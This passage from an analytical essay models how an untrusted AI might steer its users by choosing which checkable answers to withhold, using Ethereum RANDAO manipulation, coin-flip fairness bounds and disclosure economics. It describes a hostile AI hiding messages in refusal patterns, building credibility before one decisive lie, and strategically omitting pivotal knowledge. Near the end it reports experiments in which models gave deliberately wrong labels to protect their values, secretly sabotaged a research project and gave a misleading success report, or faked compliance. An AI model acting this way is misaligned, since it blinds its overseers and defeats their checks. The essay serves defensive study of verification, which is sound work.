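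These figures assume that the AI sees all ten requests in advance and knows what each answer is worth to it. If it must decide on each request before seeing the next, the best policy for a single refusal still gains about 1.3. Poor forecasts reduce its gains more. A correlation of 0.5 between its predictions and the true values halves all of them. An AI may be very good at breaking ciphers and still be a mediocre judge of what a hospital committee will do with an old file, but people who assume that it is far more capable than they are shouldn't rely on its forecasts being poor.

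### Shutting down an AI that gives up too often

As a remedy, *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* proposes limiting how often an AI can give up when its only other options are to prove or disprove a statement. The essay argues that if users shut down the AI whenever it gives up more than 1% of the time, the AI has "very little slack" to manipulate the outside world. It concedes that the AI might in theory still use the remaining 1% to gain power and destroy the world, but says that in that case people never had a chance anyway.

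The rule allows ten refusals over 1,000 requests. There are about 2.7 × 10^23 ways to place up to ten refusals among those requests, so the AI still has around 78 bits of choice. Someone who can see which requests went unanswered could read a 16-letter message from the pattern. If users apply the rule to the running total, the AI can't refuse anything until the hundredth request, and about 69 bits are left.

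In the same model as before, the ten lowest of 1,000 standard normal values add up to about −26.5 on average, so the AI gains about 26.5 standard deviations by withholding those ten answers. The table compares this gain with the gains under other quotas.

| Requests | Refusals allowed | Choice left to the AI (bits) | Average gain to the AI (standard deviations of one answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Any number | 10 | 4.0 |
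| 10 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | Any number | 1,000 | 399 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 78 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 717 | 280 |

Without a quota, the AI would refuse about 500 of the 1,000 requests. The 1% rule cuts the number of refusals by a factor of 50 but the gain by only a factor of 15, because the AI gives up its least valuable refusals first. The remaining gain of 26.5 standard deviations is smaller than the typical effect of chance. If the AI answered everything, the total value to it would vary by about 32 standard deviations from one set of 1,000 requests to another.

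Assuming a normal distribution makes the rule look more effective, however, because no request then matters far more than the others. Even the most extreme of 1,000 values is only a little over three standard deviations from the average. Real requests can be much more unequal. Suppose 999 of the archives hold old invoices and one holds evidence that would lead the hospital to switch the AI off. The AI needs to refuse only that one request, and it will still have answered 99.9% of them. Limiting how often the AI refuses therefore helps little when most of what is at stake depends on a few requests.

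The rule also works less well when questions are hard. If the staff chose their keys carefully, there may be archives that no AI can open, and the rule would shut down an honest AI for failing to open them. Users who expect honest failures on 20% of requests would have to allow 200 refusals in 1,000. But an AI that could open all the archives would then recover about 280 of the 399 standard deviations it would gain with no rule. The rule works best on questions the AI should nearly always be able to answer.

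### A lottery that people can influence only by staying silent

The model above uses invented numbers, but researchers have calculated the gain in a working system with the same structure, Ethereum. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency network whose participants keep a shared public ledger. It divides time into 12-second slots, with 32 slots to an epoch. In each slot, one participant may add a block of transactions to the ledger and collect the payments that come with it. A lottery assigns the slots, and a participant's chances are proportional to its stake, the amount of money it has deposited.

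The lottery gets its randomness from a 256-bit number called RANDAO. Whoever adds a block also signs the number of the current epoch with their private key, hashes the signature and mixes the hash into RANDAO. The value at the end of an epoch determines who gets the 32 slots of a later one. A participant has only one valid signature for a given epoch, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, so nobody can feed a number of their own choice into the lottery. A participant can either add their block, which mixes in the one correct value, or skip their slot, which leaves RANDAO unchanged. Similarly, the hospital's gate lets the AI give either the right answer or no answer.

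*Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) explains how someone can exploit this. Suppose one participant has the last two slots in an epoch. It can add both blocks, only the first, only the second or neither, and each option leads to a different final value. Since it knows its own keys, it can work out all four values beforehand and see which slots it would win with each. If adding both blocks would win it five slots in the coming epoch and skipping the last would win it nine, it can give up one block now to get four more slots later.

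Only an unbroken run of slots at the end of the epoch gives this power. If an honest participant adds a block afterwards, that block mixes in a value the manipulator couldn't predict, so skipping an earlier slot achieves nothing. A run of k slots gives 2^k options, but long runs are rare. A participant with 20% of the stake has the last slot in one epoch out of five and the last two in one out of 25.

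Alpturer and Weinberg computed the best possible strategy for any stake, accounting for the value of winning another run at the end of the next epoch. With 25% of the stake, a participant using this strategy earns 4.09% more than by participating honestly, compared with 2.99% more under an earlier strategy limited to planning one step ahead.

Their calculation counts every block as equally valuable. In practice, a participant can also earn money, called maximal extractable value (MEV), by choosing and ordering the transactions in a block. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) extended the analysis to these rewards. In one of its models, each block is worth 1, but a run of five or more consecutive blocks earns a bonus of 10. A long run might, for example, let its owner manipulate a price that other programs rely on. The table gives the results of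 both calculations, with lower bounds in the last column.

| Share of the stake | Share of slots used with the best strategy | Gain over honest participation, equal blocks | Gain over honest participation, bonus for long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 4.8% | 10.3% |
| 35% | 36.97% | 5.6% | 13.6% |

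The gains are small when the blocks are equal, because the manipulator seldom has a choice and loses a block each time it refuses. An untrusted AI is better placed because it has a choice at every request and may lose nothing by refusing. But it has to predict how people will behave, whereas the manipulator knows exactly what the result of each option will be.

The bonus more than doubles the gain for the largest participants, although their options are the same. Alpturer and colleagues describe their reward models as stylised and note that systematic profits from consecutive blocks are currently weak in Ethereum. But the comparison shows that the number of bits is a poor guide to the gain, which depends heavily on how unequal the outcomes are.

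Aiming for one particular outcome can be far more effective than trying to raise an average. According to *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, participants who temporarily controlled 33% of the network could secure a single valuable slot, known in advance, 99.5% of the time. They would start several epochs early, wait for a chance to get slots near the end of an epoch, then use those slots to win similar ones in each following epoch until the target. The attack also uses forking, creating a competing branch of the ledger, so withholding alone doesn't account for the success rate. But an AI that cared about only one of the hospital's decisions could use a long series of earlier requests in a similar way.

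Alpturer and colleagues also tested a skipped-slot penalty that would make honest participation the best strategy again. It applies to the last eight slots of an epoch and rises with the number of skips and how late they occur. For a basic penalty κ, skipping only the last slot costs 1.125κ, skipping only the eighth from the end costs about 0.14κ, and skipping all eight costs 9κ. For participants with between 5% and 10% of the stake, they calculated how large κ must be to make manipulation essentially pointless. Small honest participants miss about 1–2% of their slots by accident, but would pay little because their misses are isolated and mostly fall earlier in the epoch.

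The hospital couldn't simply copy this. Ethereum's designers know that every participant can produce its signature, and they know which slots are open to manipulation, so they can concentrate the penalty in those slots. The hospital doesn't know whether the AI was able to find the key or which refusals would serve the AI's ends.

A second proposal, *Unpredictable RANDAO*, makes it harder to look ahead by having a committee jointly produce each new value, so that nobody can calculate later values alone. Someone with k slots in a row then has k + 1 options instead of 2^k, or 11 instead of 1,024 with ten slots. The manipulator has just as many chances to stay silent, but loses the ability to work out the consequences alone in advance, which gave it much of its power.

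### Quitting a coin flip

A better procedure can reduce the gain from staying silent, but there are settings in which no procedure can remove it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved this for two computers that want to agree on a random bit by exchanging messages, like two people tossing a coin over the telephone. If one of them stops sending proper messages, the other must still settle on a bit. Cleve showed that in any such procedure with r rounds of messages, one side can shift the odds of the other's result by quitting at the right time. If the two sides agree with probability ½ + ε when both are honest, then the shift is at least

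ε / (4r + 1)

When they always agree, ε is ½ and the bound becomes 1/(8r + 2). In a procedure with ten rounds, a cheater can raise the chance of one result from 50% to at least 51.2%. With 100 rounds, the cheater can raise it to at least 50.12%.

The proof uses each side's provisional bit, which is the bit it would output if the other side stopped sending messages at that point. Before any messages, the provisional bits are independent, so they match only by chance. By the end they match much more often. At some point, one side must therefore learn something about the result before the other does, and a cheater can use this lead. It behaves honestly up to a certain round and then checks its own provisional bit. If the bit is the one it wants, it sends one more message, so that the other side can catch up, and quits in the next round. Otherwise it quits at once and leaves the other side with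 an older bit, which is less closely tied to the unwanted result. Cleve defined 4r + 1 cheaters, nearly all of this type, and showed that their average shift is at least the amount in the formula, so at least one of them must achieve it.

Even a cheater that may quit only at one fixed round, and must otherwise stay honest to the end, can achieve half of the shift in Cleve's formula. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) shows this with a variant of Cleve's argument.

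Cleve's paper also describes a procedure close to the hospital's situation. One side, Bob, picks r random bits and sends them to the other side, Alice, each encrypted under a different key. In every round, Alice sends a random bit, and Bob then sends the key to his next encrypted bit. Alice checks that the key is valid. The two bits decide one toss, and the majority of the r tosses decides the result. If Bob fails to send a valid key, Alice replaces his remaining bits with random ones.

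Bob can't lie about his bits, because Alice would notice a wrong key. But he knows the result of each toss before he reveals the key, and he can withhold the key if he doesn't like the result. Suppose there are 101 rounds and he waits for the last one. The first 100 tosses are tied with a probability of about 8%, in which case the last toss decides the winner. He loses that toss half the time, and if he then withholds the key, Alice replaces the toss with a random one, which he wins half the time. So a single refusal raises his chance of winning from 50% to about 52%.

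Bob's advantage in this majority procedure shrinks only in proportion to 1/√r, much more slowly than Cleve's lower bound. Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, later found a procedure that reduces the cheater's advantage to around 1/(4r). The provisional bits are meaningless until a secret, randomly chosen round, and final from that round on. A cheater who dislikes a provisional bit therefore can't tell whether quitting would change anything.

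Their procedure needs cryptography that the cheater can't break. If a cheater has unlimited computing power but can cheat only by quitting early, a result by Cleve and Impagliazzo implies that its advantage is at least on the order of 1/√r. This figure is more suitable for an AI that may be far better than its users at breaking codes.

All these results require the honest side to reach a decision even if the other side quits. Without that requirement, an older procedure by Manuel Blum is enough. If one side quits, the other declares it a cheater and stops without a result, and a cheater who stays to the end can't influence the bit. The hospital could do the same with a backup it doesn't need. It couldn't in the theatre example, because it needs a schedule and will choose one whether or not the AI cooperates.

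### An AI service that gains by leaving questions unanswered

The manipulators in these examples gain at someone else's expense. *Selective Response Strategies for Gen AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies a case where both sides can gain when questions go unanswered. In its model, an AI service competes with a human forum such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. When a new topic comes up, the AI has no data on it. Users who get no answer from the AI ask on the forum, and the AI can learn from their discussions. Each question the AI answers brings in revenue now but leaves it with less data to learn from later.

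In one example, the model runs for ten rounds. The usefulness of an AI answer starts at zero and rises towards 1 as data accumulates, while a forum answer is always worth 0.5. The AI can answer everyone from the beginning or stay silent for the first four rounds before doing so. At first, silence loses the AI fewer than 1% of users, because its answers would be of so little use. By the fifth round, the AI attracts about 88% of users in the model if it has stayed silent, compared with 71% if it has answered from the start. Over all ten rounds, silence raises the AI's revenue by about 5% and the total benefit to users by about 7.6%.

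So an AI that withholds answers for its own profit can leave its users better off. Taitler and Ben-Porat show that withholding can also benefit both sides, benefit users while reducing the AI's revenue, or increase the AI's revenue while harming users. In some cases the best pattern of withholding nearly doubles the benefit to users, and in others withholding can increase the AI's revenue by an arbitrarily large factor. The model is purely theoretical and assumes that the AI seeks only revenue.

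Users gain in this model because their unanswered questions lead to discussions that improve later answers. A hospital that is refused a key gets no such benefit and goes without its backup. The AI's own gains apply more easily to the hospital case. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that if the AI answers fewer questions in any one round, it has more data in every later round and at least as many users. This holds even when users are worse off, so an AI that wanted people to depend on it could have a reason to stay silent early on.

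## When true answers and refusals mislead the person who asked

Selective fulfilment can steer a hospital's plans even if nobody there draws any conclusions from the AI's behaviour. But people do believe what they find in an opened archive, and they form a view about the archives that stay shut. Information from a hostile AI can harm them even though the verifier ensures that it is genuine. According to game theory, the exception is when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed and the staff are free to ignore what they learn.

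### When interests are exactly opposed

Suppose someone working with a hostile AI has hidden a malicious program on one of a hospital's two servers, and the staff have time to search only one before the program runs. If they toss a coin to decide, they have a 50% chance of finding the program, whichever server it is on. The attackers can't lower that chance even if they know about the coin toss, because they don't know how the coin will land.

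Now suppose the AI sends the staff a true statement about the servers before they choose. The staff can still toss the coin, which gives them at least a one-half chance of success whatever their opponents plan, even if the opponents know about the statement. Their chance may be higher if the statement helps them.

The general proof works the same way. In a zero-sum game, two players have exactly opposed interests, and each has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. Extra information gives a player new strategies without removing any, because the player can always ignore it, so the old guarantee still holds. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, state as a basic property of such games that a player's equilibrium payoff cannot fall when that player learns more.

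David Blackwell had proved a more precise result in the early 1950s for one person deciding alone. One source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision if and only if the person could imitate the second source by scrambling the signals from the first. Lehrer and Rosenberg extended this to repeated two-player zero-sum games, where an informed player reveals some of the information by acting on it.

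The guarantee protects only people who choose a good strategy. If the staff always search the server that the AI mentions, the AI can truthfully report a harmless fault on whichever server is clean, and the staff will never find the program.

The guarantee is also of limited use to the hospital, because an AI whose goals are exactly opposed to the hospital's never knowingly gives an answer that helps it. If the hospital can ignore the answer and acts optimally, asking such an AI neither harms nor helps it.

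### When interests are only partly opposed

The proof needs a strategy that works against every opponent. *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* notes that the case for relying on such a strategy fails in other games, because players in them are not generally trying to minimise their opponent's reward. Players usually do better by responding to what they expect others to do. But others may behave differently once they know that a player has learned something, and this can hurt the player more than the information helps.

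*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of games in which moving first is an advantage and the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. Suppose two companies sell surgical masks in the same town, and the price of a box is 12 minus the total number of boxes they produce, in thousands. If they choose their quantities at the same time, each produces 4 thousand boxes, the price is 4 and each earns 16 thousand.

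Now suppose an AI gives the second company a correct copy of the first company's production plan every month, and the first company knows this. The first company can then produce 6, because it expects the second to see the plan and cut back to 3. The price falls to 3, so the first company earns 18 and the second earns 9. Once the first company has committed to producing 6, the second can't do better by ignoring the report, because producing 4 would earn it only 8. An AI trying to help the first company could therefore do so by giving the second company accurate reports.

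*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a loss that can fall on everyone at once. Suppose two farmers know that one of them will harvest 100 sacks of grain this year and the other none, and that each is equally likely to be the one with the grain. Each farmer values grain at the square root of the number of sacks, so the first few sacks matter most. If they agree in advance to share, each is sure of 50 sacks, worth √50, or about 7.07.

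If an accurate public forecast names the lucky farmer before the farmers have agreed to share, that farmer has no reason to do so. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks, worth 10, or nothing, for an average worth of 5. A certain harvest of 25 sacks is also worth 5, so each farmer should be willing to give up as many as 25 of the 50 sacks he would get by sharing to stop the forecast. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they traded.

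Hirshleifer added that if people can use the information to produce more, the extra output may make up for the lost insurance. In the farmers' case, the forecast would have to raise the lucky harvest from 100 sacks to 200 to bring the average back to 7.07. He also noted that a forecast does no harm if it comes out after the farmers have signed, and he thought this order the more realistic one. *The Two Faces of Information* models an economy in which public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder for them to share risks. Under some conditions the second effect is larger, and society is better off without the information even if it is free and precise.

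A hospital and a neighbouring clinic could be in the farmers' position if one of them will have to pay for an old mistake and only an encrypted archive shows which. If they received the correct key the day before they were due to agree to split the cost, they probably wouldn't make the agreement. Both would be worse off on average, even though everyone had understood the archive correctly.

If only one farmer sees the forecast and the other doesn't know this, the informed farmer signs when he will harvest nothing and refuses when he will harvest 100. His average rises from 7.07 to about 8.54, and the other farmer's falls to about 3.54. But if the other farmer knows that the informed farmer has seen the forecast, an offer to share reveals that he expects to harvest nothing. The other farmer then refuses, and both are back at 5. So a true answer can harm someone other than the person who asked,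 and it can also harm the person who asked if others know about it.

### Taking a selection at face value

Nobody in these examples misunderstands anything, but the AI can mislead more easily if the reader doesn't think about how it chose what to reveal. Suppose ten archives each hold one test result for a new heart valve. Each result is equally likely to be favourable, which counts as +1, or unfavourable, which counts as −1. The AI can open all ten archives but supplies keys only to those with favourable results, five on average.

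A reader who adds up the visible results and ignores the rest gets a total of +5 on average, but the true average is 0. The error is largest when the valve is worst. If only two results are favourable, the reader gets +2 when the true total is −6. If the hospital buys the valve whenever the visible total is positive, it will buy in 1,023 of 1,024 cases, although the true total is positive in only about 38% of cases.

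A reader who knows that the AI could open every archive and that it wants the valve to look good can count each missing result as −1 and always get the right total. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and the source's preferences may be able to learn everything from a single interested source. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, competition between interested sources is not generally enough, but it can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed. In the valve example, a second AI that wanted the hospital to reject the valve would open the archives with unfavourable results, so even the naive reader would get the right total.

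Neither good judgement nor deliberate ignorance protects the person who asked when an answer has effects whether or not they act on it. The passphrase to the diplomatic cables opened the copies on other people's computers regardless of what WikiLeaks believed about it, and a malicious program in a restored backup runs even if the staff distrust it. Some answers are also hard to ignore for social reasons. Once a patient's lawyer knows that the staff have read an altered chart, the hospital can't carry on as if they hadn't. In such cases the zero-sum guarantee fails even against an exact opponent, because the proof relies on being able to act as if the message had never arrived.

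### What a sceptical reader infers from silence

The rule of counting missing results as bad comes from an argument that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. They considered a sender who cannot lie but can choose between proving what is true and staying silent, as an AI behind the hospital's gate can.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates the argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 disclose their grades to employers. The silent students then average 2.9, and employers treat each of them as a 2.9 student, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 has a reason to disclose. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 disclose too. Each round halves the distance between the silent students' average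 and 2.0, until employers can infer from silence that a student has the lowest possible grade and nobody gains by keeping quiet. Economists call this unravelling. All firms in such a market eventually disclose, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest*.

The hospital staff can assume the worst about every unopened archive only if they know what the AI would like to hide. Selective refusal would then deceive no one, and the AI would gain nothing by hiding anything but the worst. But if the staff don't know whether the AI wants the hospital to buy the valve or reject it, a missing result could equally be good or bad. This is the normal situation with an AI whose aims are unknown.

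Unravelling also stops early if disclosure harms the sender, a point Smith credits to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Suppose an archive holds an old audit that scores a supplier between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and the AI wants the hospital to think highly of the supplier. Suppose also that handing over a key lowers the AI's payoff by 0.1 on the same scale, perhaps because it reveals that the AI can break the cipher. The AI then withholds every score below 0.2. At exactly 0.2, disclosing gives the AI 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and refusing gives it the same, because the hospital responds to a refusal by assuming the average of the hidden scores, which is 0.1.

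### Could not or would not

The most important exception for the hospital is a sender who may have nothing to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) proposes that this possibility lets company managers withhold forecasts that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. Investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news, and a manager with no news can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no news, whose news would be average if they had any.

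The hospital can't distinguish a key that the AI could not find from one that it chose to withhold, so its position is the same as the investors'. Let p be the chance that the AI can't find the key to the supplier's audit, and let T be the score that the hospital assumes after a refusal. The AI supplies the key if the true score is above T and withholds it otherwise. Refusals are then a mixture of honest failures, with an average score of ½, and withheld audits, with an average score of T/2. For the hospital's assumption to be correct on average, T must satisfy

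T = [p × ½ + (1 − p) × T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p) × T]

The denominator is the total chance of a refusal. With p = ½, the equation simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. An AI that can find the key half the time therefore hides the worst 41% of the audits it can open. The staff know this and allow for it, but their best estimate after each refusal is still 0.414, whether the real score is 0.9 or 0.05.

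For evenly spread scores, the general solution is T = √p / (1 + √p), and the total chance of a refusal is √p. The table gives the results for several values of p.

| Chance that the AI can't find the key | Share of findable audits it hides | Chance of a refusal | Share of refusals that are deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 41% | 71% | 29% |
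| 90% | 49% | 95% | 5% |

If the AI has even a 1% chance of failing honestly, it can hide 9% of the audits, although nine out of ten of its refusals are then deliberate. As the questions get harder, the AI can hide more audits, and each refusal looks less suspicious. This is a problem for the hospital because it needs the AI most for keys that are very hard to find.

Raising the stakes doesn't change these shares. If the scores followed a normal distribution, an AI that finds the key half the time would hide the worst 39%, and Smith proves that this share doesn't depend on the average or the spread. A wider spread makes the bad news worse, but it also makes the hospital more suspicious of a refusal, and the two effects cancel exactly.

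The hospital does worse if it takes every refusal for an honest failure. It then assumes a score of ½ after a refusal, so the AI hides every score below ½. With p = ½, the true average score after a refusal is about 0.42, so the hospital overrates those suppliers by about 0.08 on average.

Real senders are often more open than this theory predicts. Smith notes that managers frequently disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 analysis in which Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often they do so. The models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, but managers may also fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. An AI that expects more requests could likewise value its reputation.

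### Strategic omission of pivotal knowledge

Richard Ngo applied a similar concern to AI systems in a memo he wrote in mid-2024 while working at OpenAI. He called the concern "strategic omission of pivotal knowledge", and used "pivotal knowledge" to mean anything that would make a significant difference to humanity's ability to stay in control of AI. His examples include severe security holes in AI companies' servers, effective ways for a misaligned model to seek power, reliable alignment techniques, and facts about how well aligned current models are.

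Ngo was concerned with pivotal knowledge that has four further properties. A model can easily deny having it by saying "I don't know", without inventing a complicated lie. The model can easily tell when someone is asking for it. People can easily check it once they have it, perhaps with a model's help. They are unlikely to discover it unless an advanced model tells them.

The third property makes such questions look suitable for a verifier, but the first property puts the people asking them in the same position as Dye's investors. A test that demonstrates a security hole can rule out false reports, but it can't reveal a hole the model doesn't report.

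A model strategically omits knowledge, in Ngo's sense, if it reliably leaves that knowledge out of its answers because the knowledge is pivotal. This implies that the model answers similar questions when the answers aren't pivotal. For instance, it might report a serious security hole that people already know about, but not an equally serious one that it could exploit.

The model must first have such knowledge, which Ngo thought unlikely for the models of 2024. It must also understand three things about its situation: that it is a language model people are trying to use, that a particular question is an attempt to obtain pivotal knowledge, and that answering would weaken the position of other models, including its own later versions. Finally, it must have a goal that answering would harm, and this goal must make it withhold the knowledge however people phrase the question.

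Ngo found these conditions very plausible for models trained to carry out complex tasks over long periods. They seemed much less plausible for a base model, which has only learned to predict text and behaves very differently depending on the prompt. But a base model wouldn't need a consistent hidden goal if questions about pivotal knowledge reliably led it to imitate a deceptive character, as some questions about politics might lead it to imitate a partisan.

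Ngo also gave reasons why models might fail at this. One copy of a model doesn't know what people have asked the others, so different copies may give inconsistent answers. If a question has a unique answer that a verifier can check, one copy giving that answer shows that the others probably could have too. Better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities might also work whatever the reason for its silence, although most of them aim to improve average performance, and strategic omission is a failure in a few critical cases. AI-assisted supervision might help people notice lies, but Ngo considered omission an unusually hard kind of lie to catch, because the only way to refute "I don't know" is to get the model to give the information in another setting.

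In the disclosure model, a refusal on a pivotal question is stronger evidence of deliberate withholding if the AI rarely fails on equally hard ordinary questions, meaning security questions in which it has no stake. If it fails on 1% of the ordinary questions, 90% of its refusals on pivotal questions would be deliberate, under the same assumptions as in the table. If it fails on half of the ordinary questions, the figure is 29%. Equally hard ordinary questions are difficult to find, though, because by definition nobody knows the pivotal answers in advance.

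When Ngo published the memo after leaving OpenAI, he wrote that he considered this kind of analysis much less useful than he once had. He still thought that people testing language models for misaligned behaviour should treat strategic omission as one of the main things to look for.

### Whether current models answer according to the use

Strategic omission requires a model to adjust its answer to the purpose of the question. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that some models do this, at least in artificial settings and mostly for reasons many people would find sympathetic.

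*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) gave more than 80 models requests for dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon. Each model could help, refuse, or pretend to help by giving a deliberately useless answer. Many models preferred pretending to refusing. The tendency varied widely, even between models from the same developer, and the study found no clear cause for it. A few models, including GPT-5, almost never pretended. More capable models were not reliably more likely to pretend, but they produced more convincing fakes when told to, and these fooled every automated judge of written answers in the study. The study also cites reports by OpenAI and Anthropic of models that seemed to comply with a harmful request but actually gave a safe answer.

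The experiment listed pretending as an option, so it is weak evidence of how often models would think of it themselves. These models were protecting the public from a malicious user, but an untrusted AI could pretend for worse reasons.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question but varied what they said the answer would be used for. They gave the models records of another AI's work and asked whether that AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 records, the AI had refused on ethical grounds, for example because the operator wanted help with mass surveillance, so the correct answer was always no.

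In one version, the instructions explained that the correct label would help train this kind of refusal out of future models. Five Claude models then gave the wrong label in roughly six to nine calls out of ten. When the instructions said instead that the wrong label would have this effect, errors became much rarer, falling for one model from about three quarters of calls to about one in thirty. In some of the written reasoning, the model acknowledged the correct label and then rejected it because of what the developers would do with it.

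Models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave the wrong label in at most about one call in seven. Lynch and colleagues chose records of behaviour that Claude models tend to value and did not search as hard for subjects that might matter more to the other models, so this result doesn't show that the other models are more reliable in general.

A stricter definition of the labels made wrong answers much less common, but four of the five Claude models then declined to give a usable label in a third to three quarters of calls. When the instructions explicitly allowed declining, the Claude models mostly did so, although some still chose the wrong label in up to about a quarter of calls. Lynch and colleagues consider an open refusal acceptable and a confident wrong label a failure.

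A strict gate would have hidden that distinction from users, because they would have received only correct labels and refusals. They could easily have concluded that the model was accurate and refused difficult records, when its refusals depended on what the labels were for.

In another of their tests, each of twelve models worked on a simulated research project it had objected to. One model secretly undermined the work in about half of its 20 runs, a second did so once, and the other ten never did. Open interference was more common. Every model blocked or changed the work without permission at least twice and told the team about it.

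In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, the model reported that the job had finished successfully but did not mention that it had made the job ineffective. It disclosed this when the project leader asked directly whether the summary had omitted any changes. A model engaged in strategic omission, in Ngo's sense, would have kept concealing the change even when asked.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures. The model that interfered secretly also wrote more often than the others that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently elsewhere. The labelling result is firmer evidence, since the records stayed the same and only the stated use of the label changed.

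## What an AI gains from a record of being right

Suppose the AI has now supplied correct keys to fifty of the hospital's old archives. The staff will probably send it more requests, and harder ones. They may also start asking questions that no program can check, such as which supplier to use, or let the AI into the live patient system to look for lost keys itself. Their trust doesn't depend on what the archives contained, so a hostile AI might have supplied the keys just to earn it, even if it gained nothing from the archives themselves.

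### Friend or enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who takes advice without knowing whether the adviser is a friend, with the same interests, or an enemy, with opposite ones. An enemy would also claim to be a friend, so the adviser can show reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore has a reason to tell the truth while the stakes are low, then lie when they are high enough. It can exploit its credibility only once, because the lie reveals that it is an enemy. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the same pattern in later work on advisers, where the adviser typically builds trust first, then destroys it by exploiting it.

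A small example shows when waiting is worthwhile. The hospital gets two pieces of advice that it can't check before acting. The stake is £1,000 for the first and £10,000 for the second. Following good advice earns the hospital the stake, following bad advice loses it the same amount, and ignoring the advice earns nothing. The hospital thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend. An enemy gains whatever the hospital loses, and vice versa.

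If the enemy lies at once, it gains £1,000, but the hospital ignores it from then on. If it tells the truth first, it loses £1,000, then gains £10,000 by lying about the second matter, for a total of £9,000. So it tells the truth first. The hospital learns nothing from the good advice, since a friend would have given it too, and still believes there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend. It follows the second piece of advice as well, because doing so gains it £2,000 on average (0.6 × £10,000 − 0.4 × £10,000).

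More generally, this enemy tells the truth first if the second stake is more than twice the first. If the stakes are equal or the first is larger, it lies immediately. It would also answer a longer series of small requests correctly, giving 98 correct answers worth £1,000 each to the hospital before lying on a final request worth £100,000. An AI that loses nothing by answering correctly could wait indefinitely.

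A more suspicious hospital learns a little from the first answer. Suppose it puts the chance that the adviser is a friend at 40%, too low to risk £10,000. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth first two thirds of the time. A true first answer then raises the hospital's estimate to 50%, and the hospital follows the second piece of advice one time in five. If an enemy always told the truth first, the hospital would stay at 40% and ignore the second piece of advice, so the enemy would have given up £1,000 for nothing. Always lying first wouldn't be an equilibrium either, because one true answer would prove that the adviser was a friend, and an enemy could exploit that by telling the truth first.

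The obvious precaution is to start with small tasks and move to larger ones after each success. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that this can be best for both sides, but their model reverses the roles. The adviser's preferences are known, and the person receiving the advice may be biased. If the possible conflict of interest is large and the receiver's initial reputation is bad enough, the stakes start small and grow. A larger conflict makes them start smaller but grow faster. A biased receiver often acts against its immediate interest so that the adviser keeps sharing information. Starting small therefore gets some honest cooperation from a biased partner, but it isn't designed to expose one early. A biased partner who has behaved well until the last and largest decision has no further reason to do so.

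An AI that learns it will be replaced next month has little reason to preserve its credibility. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a model of double agents who serve two rival intelligence agencies, describes a similar problem. It concludes that such arrangements inevitably collapse, partly because they unravel as the end approaches.

### Trust that verification makes unnecessary

Suppose the hospital could run both pieces of advice through a strict gate. A lie about the second matter would count as a refusal, so the enemy would not get its £10,000 and would have gained nothing from being honest about the first. If users verify every output, the correctness of what they receive doesn't depend on whether they put the chance that the AI has good aims at 1% or 99%. Under such a scheme, credibility can still bring the AI more requests, and so more opportunities for selective fulfilment, but it can't get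 a false answer accepted.

A bounded use has to prevent people from extending their trust in the AI to things they don't verify. Otherwise, they might let it explain what an archive means, choose which archive to open next, or run the restored programs. They might also stop checking answers they used to check.

If the hospital uses an AI's record to decide when to stop checking its answers, a hostile AI can exploit that rule. Suppose a check costs £100 in staff time and an undetected wrong answer costs £1 million. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a wrong answer is above 1 in 10,000. The rule of succession, a standard estimate, puts the chance of failure on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n trials with no failures. By this estimate, the hospital should stop checking after 10,000 correct answers. But the estimate assumes that errors occur at random and at a constant rate.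 A hostile AI that understands the hospital's rule can give 10,000 correct answers and then a wrong one.

This temptation is weak for the archive keys, because one decryption takes little effort. It is much stronger for work that takes an expert a day to check.

### Ransomware and the value of a working key

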